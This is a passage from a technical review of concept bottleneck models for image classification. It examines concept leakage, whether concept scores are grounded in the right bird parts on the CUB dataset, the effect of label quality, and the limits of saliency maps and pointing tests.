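His main comparison uses only 22 of CUB's concepts. The independent CBM predicts from these alone, while the hybrid model also uses 500 unnamed neurons and is trained with the extra loss.

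| | Independent CBM | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Average concept AUC | 0.939 | 0.937 |

The hybrid model also responded well to interventions. Without the extra loss, some leaky models hardly improved when given correct concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga then listed the five largest concept weights for each species in each model, to compare how the two models use concepts. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five. Two independent CBMs that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45, and a hybrid model trained without the extra loss shared only 2.01 with the independent one. He asks why anyone who considers the independent model interpretable would not consider the hybrid interpretable too.

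One answer is that the five largest weights don't show how much the other 517 inputs contribute. Many small contributions can outweigh five large ones, and most of the 26 extra points of accuracy presumably came through the unnamed neurons. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no CBM can fully explain its predictions if its list of concepts is incomplete. But an independent CBM's prediction follows entirely from its concept scores, so a user can reproduce it even when it is wrong, though the concepts can't explain the correct species. His better argument is that a partial explanation from an accurate model is often more useful than an explanation from a model that is wrong half the time.

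He also concedes that leakage can ruin interventions in badly trained models, and that it may do so when the inputs differ from the training data. For the second point he cites *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025), which studied how models respond to corrections on such inputs. He calls worries about shortcuts legitimate too, but he regards shortcuts as a problem of neural networks in general and doesn't try to answer those worries. Reading "grey legs" from the head is a shortcut in this sense, so his case for leakage doesn't settle most of the dispute about grounding. He co-authored the locality paper by Raman and colleagues.

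Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be benign. They add that judging whether a particular case is benign requires knowing where the extra information comes from and whether the concept scores stay grounded.

### Remedies that leave leakage behind

In principle, unnamed neurons could help grounding, because the network can use them instead of its named concepts to encode information those concepts lack. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with three independent yes/no concepts and a label that was "yes" when at least two of them were true. They named only two of the concepts, whose true values leave the label undecided half the time and predict it with an AUC of 0.875. A jointly trained CBM reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must also have encoded information about the third concept.

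Giving the model a spare neuron didn't reliably fix this. The neuron captured the missing concept in only some training runs, and sometimes it held information about the two named concepts instead. A loss like Espinosa Zarlenga's, which Mahinpei and colleagues didn't use, might have divided the information more cleanly.

Mahinpei and colleagues also tried concept whitening, which makes the concept representations uncorrelated. After whitening, they could still predict each of their three concepts from the representation of any other. Uncorrelated quantities can depend on each other. For example, if s is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then s and s² have zero correlation, even though s determines s².

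Havasi and colleagues use a stricter design, the hard CBM, which passes on only a yes or no for each concept. The network therefore cannot encode "cat" rather than "dog" by scoring "fur" slightly above "tail".

Hard CBMs usually lose accuracy, and Havasi and colleagues address two causes. One cause is missing concepts, so they add a side channel of unnamed yes/no concepts that the model learns from data. Users can switch it off to get predictions based only on the named concepts. The other cause is that an ordinary model predicts each concept separately, so it can't represent the fact that fur rules out scales. Their autoregressive model instead predicts the concepts one at a time, using the photograph and the concepts it has already predicted.

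| Model on CUB | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The first model almost never gets every concept right but usually identifies the species, which is strong evidence of leakage. In the last model the two figures are nearly equal, as they would be for the species lookup table. The autoregressive design even lets the network infer one concept directly from another, since its prediction for "grey legs" can now depend on its prediction for "black cap". Havasi and colleagues didn't test which parts of the photograph their models used, but nothing in this remedy for leakage encourages a model to use the legs when predicting their colour.

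Hard concepts can also leak information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts, defined by random cuts through the data, captured a surprising amount of information about handwritten digits. Ten such concepts allow 1,024 combinations.

### A leakage of zero without any legs

Other researchers have tried to measure leakage instead of preventing it. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give an information-theoretic account that separates leakage about the label from leakage about other concepts. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use a single quantity:

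leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the remaining uncertainty about the label y, and the formula measures how much the predicted concepts ĉ reduce it once all the true concepts c are known. To estimate this reduction, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict y from c and another to predict y from both c and ĉ, then subtract the second classifier's average log loss from the first's.

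Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure on artificial data with a known amount of leakage. The estimates generally fell as the true leakage fell, but they also depended on the type of classifier and the noise in the data. A few estimates were negative, although true leakage can't be. They left real-world datasets to future work.

Even a perfect estimate of leakage would provide little information about grounding, as the example of the two bird species shows. Suppose "grey legs" is the only named concept and the model always reads it from the cap. Knowing a bird's true leg colour leaves an uncertainty of 0.325 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) about its species. Knowing the cap as well reduces this to 0.179, so the leakage is 0.146.

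If we add "black cap" to the list of named concepts without changing how the model computes "grey legs", both scores depend only on the cap. Because c now includes the cap's true value, the scores add no information beyond c and the leakage is 0, even though the "grey legs" score still doesn't use the legs.

A measure of leakage between concepts would detect the fault in this case, because the score carries more information about the cap than the true leg colour does. It would miss the fault if grey legs and black caps always occurred together, because the true leg colour would then predict the cap perfectly.

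### What the score tells its reader

Raman and colleagues list the defence of outside evidence among the misconceptions about their work. They accept that correlations can make concept predictions accurate, but they argue that a concept score should reflect whether the concept is present, and that a score based on correlations blurs the separation between concepts and labels.

The hidden legs show why that separation matters. The model effectively infers grey legs because the bird looks like species A, and the grey legs then count as a reason for predicting species A, so the explanation is circular. A user who sees a score of 0.82 also can't tell whether the legs looked greyish in poor light or weren't visible at all. This objection holds even if the correlation never changes.

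Raman and colleagues also object that such scores are less robust to changes outside the concept region. How much this matters depends on the correlation. If cap and leg colour are linked by anatomy, the link should hold as long as the images show the same species in similar proportions, but a link between leg colour and a muddy background could fail in photos from a different pond.

Their first objection is mainly to combining two different claims in one number. A model could report separately whether the legs are visible, what colour they appear to be and what colour they probably are. CUB's certainty ratings already provide labels for visibility.

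## Are the labels or the network at fault?

Developers train most CBMs on CUB's class-level vote, so these models never receive the instance-level labels or their certainty ratings. If labels are the main cause of ungrounded concepts, accurate and varied labels should ground the concepts in an ordinary network, while a network limited to small patches should still learn ungrounded concepts from class-level labels. If the network is the main cause, limiting it to small patches should help even with class-level labels, and better labels should do little for a network that processes the whole bird.

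The most direct evidence is the audit by Saralajew and colleagues. They varied both the labels and the network on CUB while keeping the same 112 concepts, but they didn't try every combination of labels and network in every test.

### How far the two sets of labels agree

The class-level label matches the worker's own judgement for about 82% of image–concept pairs. *SUB* reports almost the same figure, 82.5%. Keeping only the judgements with the highest certainty rating, about 55% of the pairs, raises agreement to just 84%, so uncertain workers aren't the main reason for the mismatch.

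Most of these pairs are concepts that are absent according to both the workers and the vote. For 17 attributes, *SUB* also did a separate count of only the photographs whose species has the attribute according to the vote. The workers had marked the attribute in 57.5% of those photographs.

Hidden parts explain at most about 6.5 of the 18 percentage points of mismatch. These are the cases where the vote marks a concept as present and the worker didn't, as can happen when a tail is hidden. In the other 11.5 points, about 64% of the disagreements, the worker marked a concept that the vote had removed, for example because only a minority of the species' photographs show the female's colours.

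A model that reported exactly what the workers saw would therefore score 82% on class-level labels, but the standard CBM in the audit scored 94.8%. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model can score well above 82% only by predicting concepts that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph, so they consider near-perfect concept accuracy a warning sign.

This is mostly right but a little too strong, because some of the disagreements are the workers' mistakes. If the workers were wrong in all of the 11.5 points and the other 6.5 were all hidden parts, a grounded model could reach 93.5% concept accuracy. The true limit could be higher, since workers also overlooked visible attributes, or lower, since they sometimes marked attributes of parts that weren't in the picture. But a model with 97% concept accuracy has almost certainly learned to predict the labels for attributes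 that its photographs don't show.

Low concept accuracies are misleading too. One CBM in *SUB* detected a substituted attribute in only 0.39% of the generated images but matched 79.4% of the class-level labels on ordinary photographs. A model that always predicts "absent" would therefore probably score about 79%. The workers marked about 5 points more concepts as present than the vote does, so this model would match about 74% of the instance-level labels.

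Given these floors, the audit provides only thin evidence for Saralajew and colleagues' conclusion that the class-level and instance-level labels describe the same attributes. Standard CBMs trained on class-level labels matched 81% of the instance-level labels, and those trained on instance-level labels matched 84% of the class-level ones. Both figures are only 5 to 7 points above the floor.

### What the true concepts can support

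The researchers then tested how well several kinds of classifier could identify the species from the workers' judgements alone, using the 112 instance-level labels for each photograph. The best, a small neural network, identified 37.5% of the test birds. Discarding the less certain judgements didn't improve this result, and discarding all but the most certain made it considerably worse.

The class-level labels wouldn't have been a useful comparison, because a lookup table would score 100%.

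CBMs on CUB often exceed 70% accuracy, so they must use information that the workers' yes/no judgements don't contain. They could still be reading each concept from the right place, because a grounded model can identify more birds than the labels it learned from would allow. Suppose one species has grey legs, another has yellow legs, and workers record the colour correctly 80% of the time. A classifier that receives a worker's label can identify 80% of the birds. A network that reads the colour from the legs can identify all of them, because training averages out the workers' mistakes and the network learns to output 0.8 for grey legs and 0.2 for yellow.

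Saralajew and colleagues accept that the labels are noisy and that a network may pick up finer visual differences, so they call 37% the centre of a "reference band" rather than an upper limit. The classifiers also had only 4,796 training photographs, about 24 per species.

### Shrinking what the network can see

To test the network's part, the researchers built a family of models that differ in one component at a time. A backbone turns the photograph, 224 pixels wide, into a grid of features. For each concept, a small head turns the features at every position into a vector z, and the model compares z with a learned vector p for that concept:

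concept score = largest value, over all positions, of cos(z, p)

The concept loss trains this part alone. The researchers then freeze the scores and fit a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the species from the 112 scores. The scores are the probe's only input, so its accuracy indicates how much information they carry about the species.

Their main comparison changes the receptive field. ResNet50 is an ordinary image network whose features can draw on most or all of the photograph. BagNet is a similar network in which each feature depends only on a small square of pixels. In BagNet-33 the square is 33 pixels wide and covers about 2% of the picture. All of these models learned from class-level labels:

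| Backbone | Share of picture per feature | Concept accuracy | Concept AUC | Species accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | most or all | 95.8% | 0.93 | 72% |
| BagNet-33 | 2.2% | 90.4% | 0.83 | 43% |
| BagNet-17 | 0.6% | 84.0% | 0.80 | 32% |
| BagNet-9 | 0.2% | 76.2% | 0.74 | 16% |

Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in ResNet50's scores comes from outside a local patch. ResNet50's probe is 29 points more accurate than BagNet-33's, and no other change they tested on a working model had as large an effect.

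But the concept predictions got worse as well. A patch 9 pixels wide is too small to show the shape of a wing, so BagNet-9 loses legitimate evidence as well as shortcuts, and it predicts concepts less accurately than always answering "absent" would. The fall from 43% to 16% is therefore weak evidence about shortcuts. Even the fall from 72% to 43% reflects both losses, because AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.83. The researchers add that changing the backbone may change more than the receptive field.

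The comparison with the 37% reference is also inconclusive. BagNet-33's probe reached 43% accuracy with class-level labels and 25% with instance-level labels, and Saralajew and colleagues place both within the reference band. That band is too wide to show whether a model's scores carry the right amount of information. The 43% is also probably an underestimate, because the probe's accuracy rose to 46% when the researchers rounded the same scores to yes or no, even though rounding can only remove information.

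The sweep also can't rule out the labels as a cause. Each species has its own list of class-level labels, so a probe could identify every bird's species from perfect predictions of those labels. The concept loss was therefore already rewarding ResNet50 for recognising the species, which the network could do because of its wide view.

### Separate heads, vector lengths and the label loss

Giving each concept its own head increased the probe's accuracy from 65% to 72% for ResNet50, and from 21% to 43% for BagNet-33. Ordinary CBMs predict every concept from one shared set of features. If this sharing encouraged the network to put species information into every concept, separate heads should have reduced that information.

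The researchers attribute this to the cosine. A vector at one position can point in the directions of two concepts at once only if those directions are similar, so "yellow wing" and "striped wing" compete when they share a head. Concept accuracy was also much lower with shared heads. The comparison is therefore a poor test of sharing in standard CBMs, which don't use cosines.

Standard CBMs multiply the cosine by the lengths of the two vectors. In one such model, the lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the scores. Setting both lengths to 1 cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%, while concept accuracy hardly changed. Saralajew and colleagues infer that the lengths carry species information. That may be true, but a network can convey species information without them, because the ResNet50 in the sweep also used pure cosines and its scores allowed 72% species accuracy. The drop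 to 3.4% could have occurred partly because the scores lay too close together for the label predictor to use.

Adding a label loss had a clearer effect. With joint training, the BagNet-33 probe rose from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%. That is worse than always answering "absent", so the model may just have been answering "present" too often. But the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold between "present" and "absent", also fell, from 0.83 to 0.72, so the label loss did make the concept scores worse. It can't be the main source of species information in the scores, though, since ResNet50's scores contained more of it without any label loss.

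### Scores that don't explain the prediction

The audit also applied probes to two existing designs, the standard CBM with joint training and the concept embedding model, which represents each concept as a vector. If a probe on the concept scores is less accurate than the model, the model may be using information that the scores don't capture.

| Model and labels | The model itself | Probe on scores | Probe on yes/no values |
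|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM, class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Concept embedding model, class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Standard CBM, instance-level | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Concept embedding model, instance-level | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

The concept embedding model's scores fall short by 7 points with class-level labels and by 15 with instance-level labels. A probe on its concept vectors closes most or all of the gap, reaching 75.0% and 68.6% respectively. This is expected because the label predictor in this design receives the vectors. A user who reads only the scores therefore misses part of the reason for the prediction.

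The standard CBM's label predictor receives only the concept scores, so no information can bypass them. The model's 3.6-point gap with class-level labels must therefore come from how the researchers fitted the probe, and some of the concept embedding model's 7-point gap may have the same cause. Saralajew and colleagues say the CBM's gap may be a sign of another pathway, but they also mention the difference in training as an explanation. The 15-point gap is too large to dismiss as an effect of how the probe was fitted.

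The instance-level results suggest that labels alone will not remove species information. The standard CBM's yes/no values supported 52% accuracy, compared with 37.5% for the workers' yes/no judgements. Averaging out the workers' mistakes, species cues or the joint training could each explain some of this difference.

Another check compares a model's rounded scores with the 200 lists of class-level labels. The concept embedding model's output differed from the nearest species' list in only 3.9 of the 112 concepts on average, while the workers' judgements for a photograph differ from the list for its own species in about 20. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because the nearest list may belong to another species, but a model that behaved like a lookup table would produce this pattern. The BagNet-33 model's output was also close to a species' list, differing in 5.4 concepts on average,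 so small patches evidently didn't stop it from learning which attributes belong together.

### Heads that stand in for bodies

The audit's results so far all concern how much information the scores carry about the species. To find out where the scores come from, Saralajew and colleagues used what they call the fully constrained model, a BagNet-33 with separate heads, cosine scores and no label loss. Each of its concept scores comes from one winning patch, so they could locate the evidence without a saliency method. Following Huang and colleagues, they measured pointing accuracy, here the share of cases where the patch's centre lay within about 34 pixels of the annotated part.

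They trained one version on class-level labels and another on instance-level labels:

| Part | Class-level labels | Instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With class-level labels, the model read many body, wing and tail concepts from the head. Both versions of the model used the same 2% patches, so the labels must have caused the difference. This is the audit's best evidence about grounding. A restricted receptive field limits how much of the image the model uses at once, but the training labels determine which patch it learns to rely on. Class-level labels let it rely on the head because a bird's head is a good guide to its species.

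The test includes only cases in which the worker was fairly sure the concept was present, the model predicted the concept and the part was visible. The model therefore used the head even when the right part was visible.

The 0.80 for head concepts is weak evidence that the model reads each concept from the right place, because a model that reads everything from the head will also read head concepts from the head. The high score for the Five of Clubs in the playing-card study had the same flaw. The fall to 0.59 with instance-level labels doesn't necessarily mean that the model got worse at reading head concepts for the right reason.

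Many errors remained even with instance-level labels. A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the picture, so the results for tails and legs are no better than random points would give. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that tails and legs are difficult because they are small and lie at the edge of the bird.

A stricter test used pairs of concepts with the same description but different parts, such as a white belly and a white throat. It measured how often the winning patch for one concept was closer to its own part than to the other, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. The model scored 51.9% with class-level labels and 56.9% with instance-level labels, so even with instance-level labels it could barely tell the two parts apart.

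That doesn't refute the case for better labels, which required both that labels mark only what is visible and that concepts vary independently of each other. Instance-level labels bring CUB closer to meeting the first condition but not the second, because a crow's head still predicts a black wing.

### Blurring the right part and the wrong one

The audit's last test blurs the part that a concept refers to and measures how far the score falls. As controls, the researchers also blurred an unrelated part or a random area. They ran this on the constrained model and the concept embedding model, both trained on class-level labels. Subtracting their published differences gives the effect of each blur:

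| Average fall in the concept score | Constrained model | Concept embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| Concept's own part blurred | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| Unrelated part blurred | 0.284 | 0.031 |
| Random area blurred | 0.082 | 0.017 |

The constrained model's scores run from −1 to 1, and the other model's run from 0 to 1. The models also have different backbones, and the researchers cropped the photographs differently for each, so the useful comparisons are within each column.

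In the constrained model, blurring an unrelated part of the bird had about two thirds of the effect of blurring the right part. Blurring a random area had a much smaller effect than blurring the right part, but a random area may contain mostly background, so the unrelated part is the fairer control. Most of the model's sensitivity also came from the head, with scores falling by 0.755 when the blurred part was on the head and by 0.135 for other parts. This agrees with the pointing test and doesn't depend on where the peaks lie.

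Blurring the right part barely changed the concept embedding model's scores, and blurring an unrelated part changed them about 90% as much. Raman and colleagues found nearly the same thing on CUB when they blacked out parts instead of blurring them. A score close to 1 may barely change when the model loses evidence, but that wouldn't explain why blurring the right part had little more effect than blurring an unrelated one.

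Blurring the part a concept describes changed this model's species prediction in 19.4% of cases. In those cases, a user would see a different species with almost the same list of concepts. But blurring any part of an image can change a network's output, so this rate needs the same controls as the concept scores.

No result in the audit isolates the effect of a wide receptive field on grounding. The sweep varies the receptive field but measures species information instead of grounding. The pointing test measures location but uses only BagNet-33, because the other models don't provide comparable maps. The blur test could compare models with different receptive fields, but its two models differ in too many other ways. The audit therefore gives good evidence that class-level labels cause misplaced concepts and that a wide receptive field lets more species information into the scores, but much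 less evidence that a narrow receptive field makes concepts grounded.

### Better labels in an ordinary network

*SUB* changed the labels but kept an ordinary network. Its images show generated birds with one attribute swapped, so a grounded model should report the new attribute and not the old one.

| Training and labels | Reports the new attribute | Reports the replaced attribute |
|---|---|---|
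| Independent, class-level | 40.8% | 48.4% |
| Independent, instance-level | 32.8% | 26.4% |
| Joint, class-level | 34.3% | 46.0% |
| Joint, instance-level | 27.1% | 32.9% |
| People | 94.0% | 3.2% |

*SUB* emphasises the middle column, in which instance-level labels seem to make things worse. But models trained on those labels predict "present" less often in general, so comparing the two columns is a better test. With class-level labels, both models predicted the missing attribute more often than the visible one. With instance-level labels, the independent model predicted the visible attribute more often, by about 6 points, while the joint model still predicted the missing one more often, also by about 6. Instance-level labels helped an ordinary network, but fell far short of fixing the problem.

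The concept embedding model did better in this test than its unresponsive scores in the audit would suggest, with 45.7% for the new attribute and 12.8% for the old. However, the version in *SUB* matched only 81.3% of CUB's labels, compared with 94.9% for the version in the audit.

Ramachandram's part-based model points the same way, since it learned from instance-level labels but still needed a location loss to find the right parts.

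The playing-card experiment is the main evidence that labels can be enough. Furby and colleagues used an ordinary network whose receptive field covered all three cards, so a wide receptive field doesn't by itself make a network ungrounded. But cards are much easier than birds, because nothing is hidden and no label is wrong.

Raman and colleagues traced the success of adversarial attacks on independent shapes to the network's depth and not to its receptive field, whereas the receptive field had the largest effect in the audit. These findings don't conflict, because the attacks involve deliberately altered pixels, while the audit concerns information about the species in ordinary photographs.

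Such an adversary could fool even BagNet. Its score for a concept is the maximum over all patches, so painting a convincing patch of yellow feathers in the sky could raise the score for "yellow wing".

### Beyond birds

The audit covers only one dataset, CUB, and its figures are not meant as estimates for CBMs in general. But CUB is unusually influential. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) counted 123 papers on CBMs since 2020, 72 of which used it. If CUB's labels cause much of the problem, then much of the literature has tested networks under conditions that make them more likely to fail.

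Medical images would be a good place to check, because a finding such as a fracture has a definite location and doctors can outline it. The closest existing study, by Furby and colleagues on chest X-rays, didn't vary the network. *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) changes the model instead, tying each concept to localised evidence in medical images so that a user can inspect it. It reports predictive performance comparable to standard CBMs. This suggests that such a design needn't reduce accuracy, but we can't tell from this whether better labels would have achieved the same grounding.

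There seems to be no comparable test on text. Such a test should be easier to run, since a concept region in text is a set of words. In a restaurant review, the evidence for "good food" might be one sentence about the soup, but a model could instead predict the concept from praise for the service. A version of BagNet for text would score each sentence separately.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

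Skirzyński and colleagues argue that tests on existing datasets can confuse faults in a model's design with faults in the data. They built data generators that avoid this. One draws fictional robots with nine body parts, each of which takes one of two main forms. Researchers can choose how often each robot appears, which concepts have labels and how many labels are wrong.

One of their experiments shows how this helps. They gave four kinds of CBM a list of concepts that left out some types of foot. Even after someone corrected every listed concept, none of the four classified robots better than an ordinary network, which reached 88%. With the complete list, the standard CBM reached 92%. The researchers had changed only the concept list, so they could attribute the standard CBM's lower accuracy with the shorter list to the data. They didn't test which part of the image the models used to predict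 each concept.

The same robots could answer that question. The experiment needs at least two sets of training images of the same size, one in which the body parts vary independently and one in which they come in a few fixed combinations, like the attributes of a species. It also needs two networks that differ only in their receptive field. After training, the researchers would replace one body part in a test image and leave every other pixel alone. The measure of grounding would be:

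G = average score change when the concept's own part changes − average score change when another part changes

| | Wide receptive field | Narrow receptive field |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed combinations | G should be low | Low if the data are at fault, high if the network is |
| Independent parts | High if the data are at fault, low if the network is | G should be high |

The two undecided cells would help show whether the data or the network is at fault. If both values are intermediate, both causes contribute. The playing card results suggest a high value for the wide network with independent parts, and the audit's pointing test suggests a low one for the narrow network with fixed combinations, so the data seem more likely to be at fault. But those results come from different images and measures.

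A third set of images could keep the parts independent but hide some of them behind an object without changing their labels. That would separate the harm done by wrong labels from the harm done by correlated concepts, which instance-level labels on CUB can't do.

A rougher version is possible with real birds. It would train ResNet50 and BagNet-33 once each with class-level labels and once each with instance-level labels, crop every photograph the same way, and run the blur test on all four models. Saralajew and colleagues have already reported results for all but ResNet50 with instance-level labels.

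## Do saliency maps and masking show what a model uses?

The robot experiment would measure grounding by replacing one body part and keeping the rest of the picture unchanged. Most published tests of CBMs rely instead on saliency maps, pointing scores or masks. Each of these can mislead even when used correctly, so some of the evidence about birds and X-rays is weaker than it looks.

### How three methods make a map

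Integrated Gradients compares the photograph x with a baseline image x̄ that should contain no evidence. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, define it as follows, where S is the score and i is a pixel:

attribution of pixel i = (x_i − x̄_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x_i dα

The integral is the average slope of the score with respect to pixel i as the baseline gradually turns into the photograph. The attributions add up to the photograph's score minus the baseline's.

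Let w = 1 if a photograph shows a red wing and 0 if it doesn't, and let h be the same for a black crown. Suppose the "red wing" score is min(1, w + h), so either cue is enough for a full score. In a photograph with both, the plain gradient misses both cues. It is 0 for each because a small change in one leaves w + h above 1. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient as w and h rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient is 1 for each cue until both reach one half and 0 after that, so the method finds both cues and gives each 0.5.

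But the result depends on the baseline. If the baseline image already had a black crown, the score would stay at 1 from baseline to input and both cues would get 0. With an all-black baseline, x_i − x̄_i is 0 at every black pixel, so a perfectly black wing gets no attribution for "black wing". Margeloiu and colleagues avoided this by using random noise as the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, traces many failures to choices that papers leave unstated, including the baseline.

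Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the score back through the network layer by layer. Suppose a neuron with relevance 1 received +3 from the wing, +1 from the crown and −2 from a branch. The basic rule divides the relevance in proportion to these contributions, giving 1.5, 0.5 and −1. A common alternative, the α1β0 rule, divides it among only the positive contributions, giving 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

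Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. It weights each map by the average slope of the score with respect to the map's values, adds the weighted maps and sets negative results to zero. Suppose one feature map has weight 0.5 and values of 4 at the wing and 0 at the crown, and another has weight −0.5 and values of 1 at the wing and 3 at the crown. The weighted sum is 1.5 at the wing and −1.5 at the crown. The crown lowers the score as much as the wing raises it, but the final map shows only the wing.

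### Networks with random weights

Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that a saliency map can't explain what a network has learned if it looks the same without the learned weights. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps at each stage. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way down, hardly changed. Neither did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that map by Grad-CAM's. (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a bug that had kept some of the guided backpropagation maps identical. In their own version, the map still stayed the same when they randomised the last layer.)

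When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a model's layers block by block, the signs of the Integrated Gradients attributions changed almost at once, but the outline of a bird stayed visible even after several blocks. The outline remains because Integrated Gradients multiplies each slope by x_i − x̄_i, so the picture still shows in the attributions when the slopes are random.

This weakens the evidence from the "wing pattern" maps that Margeloiu and colleagues made with Integrated Gradients. Such a map could show the whole bird whatever the score depended on. They also had doubts about using saliency methods on concept bottlenecks. They computed the maps on training photographs, which a network may partly have memorised. But their plain-gradient maps missed the legs too, and that method passed the randomisation test.

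Furby and colleagues made their chest X-ray maps with Guided Grad-CAM, which failed that test. Their main contrast still holds, because all the maps for one X-ray start from the same picture, so any difference between the maps for different findings must come from the model. The maps differed clearly only for the models with instance-level labels. The share of relevance inside the radiologists' outlines is less trustworthy. The guided backpropagation step behaves much like an edge detector, so some of that relevance may follow edges in the X-ray.

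Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, think the randomisation test is too harsh on some methods. They point out that most standard test images show one object in the middle. A method may highlight that object for both a trained and an untrained network, so similar maps don't prove that it ignores the weights. They placed pairs of small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one.

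Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that the randomisation test favours noisy maps. It scores a method highest when its maps before and after randomisation barely resemble each other, and two maps of pure noise barely resemble each other either. When the researchers scored maps by how well they matched the effect of covering parts of the image, the ranking reversed, with guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation doing better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. Failing the randomisation test is therefore a reason to suspect a method, but it doesn't settle whether its maps are useful.

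### Why maps for different concepts can look alike

Sixt and colleagues found a more specific fault in the α1β0 rule. It ignores negative contributions, so each layer can mix relevance but not cancel it. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 75% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 25% to the other one. "Red wing" starts with all its relevance on the left neuron and "black crown" with all of it on the right. After one layer, the left neuron has 0.75 for "red wing" and 0.25 for "black crown". The gap between the two concepts halves with every layer, to 0.03 after five and 0.001 after ten, when they have practically the same map.

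In VGG-16, a common image network, the α1β0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on one image were almost identical.

That raises a doubt about the 2023 bird study by Furby and colleagues, in which "brown crown" and "pointed wings" had similar maps. They also used VGG-16, with the α1β0 rule in the seven convolutional layers nearest the image, but they used other rules in the layers above, where the problem is much less likely to arise. In a standard VGG-16, a feature in the seventh layer depends on a square of the image only 40 pixels wide, so mixing below that layer can't carry relevance from a wing to a head 100 pixels away. Sixt and colleagues found that with a similar combination of rules, the upper layers could still change the coarse distribution of relevance, though not the fine detail.

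The fine detail in those bird maps is therefore not very reliable, but this fault doesn't explain why the most salient pixel was about 100 pixels from the correct part. The plain gradient, which doesn't have the fault, missed the part by a similar distance.

The playing-card experiments provide a check that the bird studies lack. Relevance propagation mostly highlighted the right card in models trained on varied hands, so it can evidently detect grounded concepts when a CBM has them.

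*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) suggests reading such maps as showing which input information a network uses, rather than as giving each pixel a score. On that reading, two concepts computed in different ways from the same part of the bird could have the same map, and a user couldn't learn from the map how the computations differ.

### Maps compared with doctors' outlines

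*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) found that seven saliency methods located findings less accurately than a human benchmark. Grad-CAM fell furthest below the benchmark on findings that were small or had complex shapes, and it located findings better when the model was more confident.

Furby and colleagues used the outlines from this study to evaluate their X-ray models. A model could therefore use the right evidence and still have a low share of relevance inside a small outline because the map is coarse.

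The benchmark also can't distinguish an inaccurate map from a model that relies on the wrong part of the image. If a network recognised an enlarged heart by the patient's pacemaker, an accurate map would highlight the pacemaker and count as a miss. A map that always highlighted the heart would score better, even though it would misrepresent what the network used.

### A peak in the right place

A pointing score depends only on a map's peak, so it loses most of the information about where the concept score came from. Suppose a concept score is the sum of contributions from 49 positions. The wing's position contributes 0.10 and each of the other 48 contributes 0.05, so the total is 2.5. The peak is on the wing and counts as a hit, even though 96% of the concept score comes from other positions.

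Even a sharp peak marks a position in the network's features, and the features at that position can depend on pixels elsewhere in the photograph. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in prototype networks and proposes metrics for the mismatch and a way to reduce it.

The network may also use the wrong property of the right part. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) trained ProtoPNet, a prototype network, on CUB after compressing the photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files. When a test photograph of one of these species was compressed, the network found a strong match between part of the bird and a prototype. The match was much weaker for the uncompressed version, although people can barely see the difference.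 The network had learned to use traces of compression, which can't be seen from a map that peaks on the bird's head.

They also added noise too faint for people to notice, changing each colour value by at most 8 out of 255. The network then matched a prototype of a bird's head to another bird's belly, while still naming the species correctly. As with other adversarial attacks, the limitation is that such noise wouldn't occur by chance. The compression result is more worrying because nobody designed those files to fool the network. ProtoPNet has no named concepts, but CBMs that match image features to prototypes could have the same weakness.

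Evidence that a model read a concept from the wrong part of an image can be stronger than evidence that it read from the right part. In the constrained model of the CUB audit, each concept score comes from a single small patch. If the patch for a wing-colour concept shows only the head, the score can't have come from the wing. But if the patch is on the wing, the score might still depend on the feathers' texture rather than their colour.

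### Hiding one of two sufficient cues

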